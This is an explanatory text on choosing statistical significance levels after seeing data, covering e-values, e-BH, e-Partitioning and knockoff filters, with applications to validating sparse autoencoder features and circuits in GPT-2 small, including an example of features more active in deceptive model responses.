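If the researcher fixes a in advance, the formula is the usual rule that a null feature is reported with probability at most a. If a depends on the data, the formula works like a fine for each false report, of 20 at a level of 0.05 and 5 at a level of 0.20. The average fine over many repetitions must be at most 1.

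An ordinary p-value fails this test. If a researcher moves from 0.05 to 0.20 after missing the first cutoff, the average fine is 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75, the same as Hemerik and Koning's ratio. If she instead uses the p-value itself as the level whenever it falls between 0.05 and 0.20, the average is 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39.

Koning shows that one alternative, requiring the error rate among tests at each chosen level to stay below that level, is too strict to be useful. Suppose a cautious researcher tests at 0.01 but claims a level of 0.02 whenever the result passes. She is overstating her error rate, yet she uses 0.02 only for results that have passed, so for a null feature the error rate at that level is 100%. Only a test that never reports anything at a level of 1 or below could satisfy this rule for every way of choosing the level.

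### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, interpret it as the amount a researcher ends up with after betting 1 unit against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because a fair bet is unlikely to multiply her stake many times.

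Suppose a researcher has pairs of responses to the same prompt, one deceptive and one honest, and a null feature is equally likely to be more active in either response. For each feature, the researcher starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.5 whenever the feature is more active in the deceptive response, and by 0.5 whenever it is more active in the honest one. For a null feature, the average multiplier is 1, so the product is an e-value if the pairs are independent. The table shows possible results after 20 pairs.

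| Pairs in which the deceptive response is higher | Ordinary p-value (one-sided) | E-value | Lowest level the e-value allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.058 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 13.7 | 0.073 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 41 | 0.024 |

A researcher may report the feature at level a only if the e-value is at least 1/a, which is 20 for a level of 0.05, 10 for 0.10 and 5 for 0.20. With 15 pairs, the e-value is too small for 0.05 but large enough to report the feature at 0.10. With 14 pairs, it is too small even for 0.20, a level the researcher might be tempted to choose because the ordinary test just misses 0.05.

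This rule satisfies the criterion. When the researcher reports a null feature at level a, the fine is 1/a, which the rule ensures is no more than the e-value. When she reports nothing, the fine is zero. The fine therefore never exceeds the e-value, and since the e-value averages at most 1, so does the fine, however she chose a.

Koning also proved the converse. A researcher who can choose any level can always choose the p-value itself, which makes the fine 1/p. The criterion therefore holds for every possible choice only if the average of 1/p is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A p-value is thus valid for levels chosen after seeing the results if and only if its reciprocal is an e-value. Ordinary p-values fail this condition because the average of 1/p is infinite.

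E-values are also easy to combine. Their average is an e-value even if they come from the same data, so a researcher who tries five ways of pooling the tokens can average the five results instead of publishing the best one. If one method gives 100 and the others give 0, the average is 20. The product of e-values from independent datasets is also an e-value. A feature with an e-value of 5 in a first search and 8 on fresh responses has a combined e-value of 40. With an ordinary test on the fresh responses, the researcher would have to discard the first result or find another way to combine the two.

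### What the freedom costs

Standard statistical software usually produces p-values, not e-values. A researcher can convert a p-value with a calibrator, which is a decreasing function that turns any valid p-value into an e-value. Ramdas and Wang show that a decreasing function qualifies if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One example is

e = 0.5/√p.

This calibrator turns p = 0.01 into e = 5, which supports a report only at a level of 0.20. A report at 0.05 requires an e-value of 20, or a p-value of about 0.0006. Another of their calibrators, 1/√p − 1, turns p = 0.01 into 9, which supports a level of about 0.11. The researcher has to choose between calibrators before seeing the p-value, because picking the larger result afterwards would break the guarantee.

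A calibrator that covers every possible level loses much of its power by allowing for levels the researcher would never use. A researcher who knows she will consider only 0.05 and 0.20 can do much better by setting e to 20 for p up to 0.03, to 5 for p between 0.03 and 0.11, and to 0 otherwise. The area under this function is 0.03 × 20 + 0.08 × 5 = 1, so it is a valid calibrator.

| Level claimed | p-value needed if the level is fixed in advance | Needed with the two-level plan | Needed with 0.5/√p |
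|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The two-level plan is the closest honest version of "try 0.05, then 0.20", and its drawbacks are modest. It would still exclude a feature with p = 0.15. The researcher could change the steps to include such a feature, but a claim at 0.05 would then require a p-value below about 0.017.

Building an e-value directly from the data usually loses less evidence than converting a p-value, but it still loses some. In Koning's example, two bell curves have averages one standard error apart. Both tests use the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second curve explains the data than the first. An ordinary test at 0.05 requires a ratio of about 3.14, while the e-value test requires 20, so the chance of detecting the effect falls from about 26% to under 1%. For an effect of three standard errors, with an e-value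 designed for it, the chance falls from 91% to 69%.

More data quickly reduces this disadvantage, because e-values tend to grow exponentially when the effect is real. If a feature is truly more active in 75% of the deceptive responses, the e-value in the pair example typically reaches 5 after about 12 pairs and 20 after about 23. A researcher who can easily produce more responses may therefore do better to collect 11 more pairs than to relax the level from 0.05 to 0.20.

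Exact e-values often need strong assumptions about the data, such as a known upper limit on the activations. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) develops versions that are approximately valid in large samples under weaker assumptions and lose less power. These would suit a test of one feature on thousands of responses, but a search through 65,536 features depends on extreme results, where large-sample approximations tend to be least reliable.

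They also describe an older alternative called alpha-spending, in which the researcher divides a total error rate among planned analyses. With a total of 0.05, she might allow 0.03 for the first analysis and 0.01 for each of two others. This keeps the ordinary guarantee, but each analysis has less power than it would at 0.05, and she can't add a fourth because the full 0.05 is already allocated.

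### Lists of features

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, extended the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

m/(qk).

The procedure then reports the first k features. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this is the same as applying BH to the reciprocals of the e-values. With 89 candidates and 6 reported features, each reported feature needs an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, at q = 0.05. At q = 0.20, the minimum is about 74.

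The proof resembles the one for a single feature. If a researcher reports k features, each null feature among them adds 1/k to the false share of the list. Its e-value is at least m/(qk), so 1/k is at most q/m times that e-value. Adding these bounds over the null features and taking the average gives a false discovery rate of at most q × m0/m, where m0 is the number of null features. The proof doesn't depend on how the features are related, so e-BH needs no correction for correlated features.

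Also, no step requires q to be fixed, so the researcher may run e-BH at several values of q and choose one afterwards. The average of the false share divided by the chosen q will still be at most 1. BH on p-values does not guarantee this. If all features are null and the tests are independent, a researcher who moves from q = 0.05 to q = 0.20 after an empty list gets an average of 1.75, the same as with a single test. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (Fischer and Sechidis, 2025) shows that the average becomes infinite if the researcher always picks the lowest q that yields a discovery.

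A researcher who starts with p-values needs much smaller ones to be free to change q after seeing the results. With BH at q = 0.05, six of 89 features pass if their p-values are all below about 0.0034. To reach an e-value of 297 with the calibrator 0.5/√p, each would need a p-value below about 0.000003. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which also works for any correlation between features, would require about 0.0007. Someone who worries only about correlated features should use that correction, and use e-values only if the freedom to change q is worth the stricter threshold.

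### Choosing the list first

BH's guarantee doesn't cover features that a researcher picks from its list by name. Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025) point out in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* that it doesn't even cover the features with the smallest p-values if the researcher decides how many to keep after seeing the p-values.

With e-values, the proof above works for any list of k features whose e-values are all at least m/(qk), whether or not they are the largest. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that no analogous result holds for p-values. A researcher can therefore pick the features first, for any reason, and then calculate the level that the evidence supports:

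q = m / (k × smallest e-value on the list).

Suppose a researcher searches 65,536 features and reports 100 at q = 0.10, which requires e-values of at least about 6,600. If the researcher then keeps only the five with names related to deception, and their smallest e-value is 200,000, the level of the short list is about 0.07. If their smallest e-value is 20,000, the level is about 0.66, and readers will see that the evidence for those five is weak.

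Goeman and colleagues get lower levels from the same e-values. They consider every possible set of null features. For each set, they calculate the share of the proposed list that would be false if exactly those features were null, then divide it by an e-value for the whole set, such as the average of its members' e-values. The largest result is the level of the list. One of these sets is the true set of null features, so a bound that holds for every set also holds for the true one.

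With two features, whose e-values are 7.5 and 2.5, there are three lists to consider:

| List | Level from the e-BH formula | Level from e-Partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with e = 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Both features | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Feature with e = 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The level for the list of both features is the highest result from three cases. If only the weaker feature is null, half of the list is false, and dividing 0.5 by that feature's e-value of 2.5 gives 0.20. If both are null, the whole list is false, and dividing 1 by their average e-value of 5 also gives 0.20. If only the stronger one is null, the result is lower, so the level is 0.20. At that level, e-BH reports nothing, while e-Partitioning lets the researcher report the stronger feature or both.

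The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, but Goeman and colleagues found a shortcut that makes checking a list practical when each set's e-value is a simple average. They also show that a researcher can switch to a stricter standard after seeing the results. If several features each qualify as a list of one at level q, she can report them all together, and the probability of any false positive is at most q.

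Every method that controls the false discovery rate is a special case of e-Partitioning, but not every method lets researchers make choices after seeing the results. Goeman and colleagues improved the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction so that researchers can choose among several lists afterwards, but researchers still can't change q, because the e-values in that version depend on it. Goeman and colleagues couldn't find a similar extension of BH itself, the method researchers use most.

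### Knockoffs with a level chosen later

The knockoff filter, which compares each feature with a synthetic counterpart, particularly needs a flexible level q because it must report either no features or at least 1/q features. At q = 0.05, it can't report any features unless it reports at least 20.

Fischer and Sechidis developed a method that can report features even when the original filter returns an empty list. The researcher goes down the ranking and reports the features that beat their twins, stopping before the first comparison in which a twin wins by a similar margin. A list of k such features has a level of 1/k, so a list of six has a level of about 0.17. When the original filter finds features, the new method keeps the same list and often attaches a lower level to it.

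They tested this in 2,000 simulated studies with three real variables and an initial level of 0.20. In the 1,490 studies where the original filter found nothing, the new method reported 3.27 variables on average, at an average level of 0.313. In the other 510, the new method reported the same variables as the original, at an average level of 0.178. The average share of false discoveries stayed below 0.20.

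Fischer and Sechidis describe the improvement as a "free lunch" because the new method never reports fewer features, and raises the level only when the original filter would have reported nothing. But the researcher gives up the ordinary guarantee, and readers who ignore the level can be misled. Suppose every feature is null, so that each comparison with a twin is a coin toss. In roughly a quarter of searches, the method reports one feature at a level of 1. In an eighth it reports two features at 0.5, and in a sixteenth three features at 0.33. About half of the searches report something, and every reported feature is false. The criterion is still satisfied, because 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/16 × 3 and so on adds up to 1.

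This shows why the chosen level has to appear next to the results. If a report lists two features without saying that the level was 0.5, readers can't tell how weak the guarantee is. Fischer and Sechidis suggest that researchers who don't want to report such a high level can return an empty list instead.

The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the claims made at any one level. If many researchers choose their levels after seeing the data, readers can't assume that null features pass at 0.05 only 5% of the time. Chugg and colleagues make the same point about confidence intervals and don't say whether this kind of guarantee is better than the ordinary one. The guarantee is probably most useful for an exploratory list with a clearly stated level, and least useful for a decision that depends on one feature and needs a known error rate.

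### Ablation tests on GPT-2 small

Khera applied e-BH to SAE features in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. The method runs the model with and without a feature and builds an e-value from the paired results, so it tests whether the model needs the feature for a task. It therefore addresses both the objection that associations don't establish causes and Enkhbayar's objection that interventions don't solve the multiple testing problem.

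The main experiment used GPT-2 small, a small, old language model, and a standard task about names. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Of 89 candidate features, e-BH selected six at q = 0.05, while Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data. Five of the six features had published interpretations that fit the task.

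The comparison with knockoffs is less impressive than it looks. The standard filter can't report fewer than 20 features at q = 0.05, so it would have returned an empty list even if it had ranked the same six features first. The two methods also test different hypotheses, because a feature can affect the model's output without improving a prediction that already uses all the other features. A fairer comparison would have used the later method of Fischer and Sechidis, which could have reported six features at a level of 0.17.

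The e-BH result itself is stronger. All six e-values must have been at least 297, which also limits the level of any shorter list. For the five features with fitting interpretations, the level is at most 89/(5 × 297), or 0.06. For any one of the six alone, the guaranteed level rises to 0.30, unless its e-value was well above 297. These figures assume that the ablation results were not used to select the 89 candidates.

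Khera also checked the method on an artificial task where the right answers were known. It made no false discoveries in ten runs at q = 0.05, and it found features with large effects more often than those with small ones. This result fits the mathematical guarantee and suggests the method is cautious, but ten runs are too few to measure a low error rate. A method that made a false discovery in a quarter of all runs would still have a 6% chance of making none in ten. None of the experiments involved deception, where ablation would be harder to interpret because removing a feature can stop a lie just by disrupting the model.

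### Checking the results while they come in

Researchers often look at an experiment while it runs and stop when the result seems clear. With an ordinary test at 0.05, looking ten times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive risk to about 19%. E-values built up step by step, as in the pair example, avoid this problem. If the feature is null, the bets are fair at every step, so no stopping rule can make them profitable on average. The probability that the running total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the researcher looks. Khera's method uses e-values of this kind.

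*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same idea to measure the size of an effect. The researcher decides which prompts and interventions the claim covers and scores each test from 0 to 1. The researcher then places a separate series of bets against each possible average score, and the values not ruled out form an interval. With at least 95% probability, the interval contains the true average at every point in the experiment, so the researcher can stop whenever it is narrow enough.

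Asiaee tried this on circuits in GPT-2 small, using the same task about names. Each test restored a group of the model's components in a run with a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. For a circuit of 13 components, the estimated average was 97%. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method that also allows repeated checking but doesn't adjust for how much the scores vary. To establish at least 95%, the betting method needed 357 tests, while the simpler method had not done so after 2,000.

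These intervals apply to one claim chosen in advance. For a researcher who scans many components and reports the best, Asiaee recommends the Bonferroni correction for now and names e-BH as the next step. With 10,000 features, the correction raises the total each bet must reach from 20 to 200,000. Because the total grows exponentially when an effect is real, reaching 200,000 takes only about four times as many tests as a single claim needs. If 50 features pass, e-BH at q = 0.05 lowers the required total to 4,000, which takes a little under three times as many tests as a single claim.

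Asiaee allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they give those results less weight so that the average still refers to the original claim. But somebody has to choose the original claim, and that choice can matter more than any error rate. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version of it after swapping internal values between images. The two agreed in 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.
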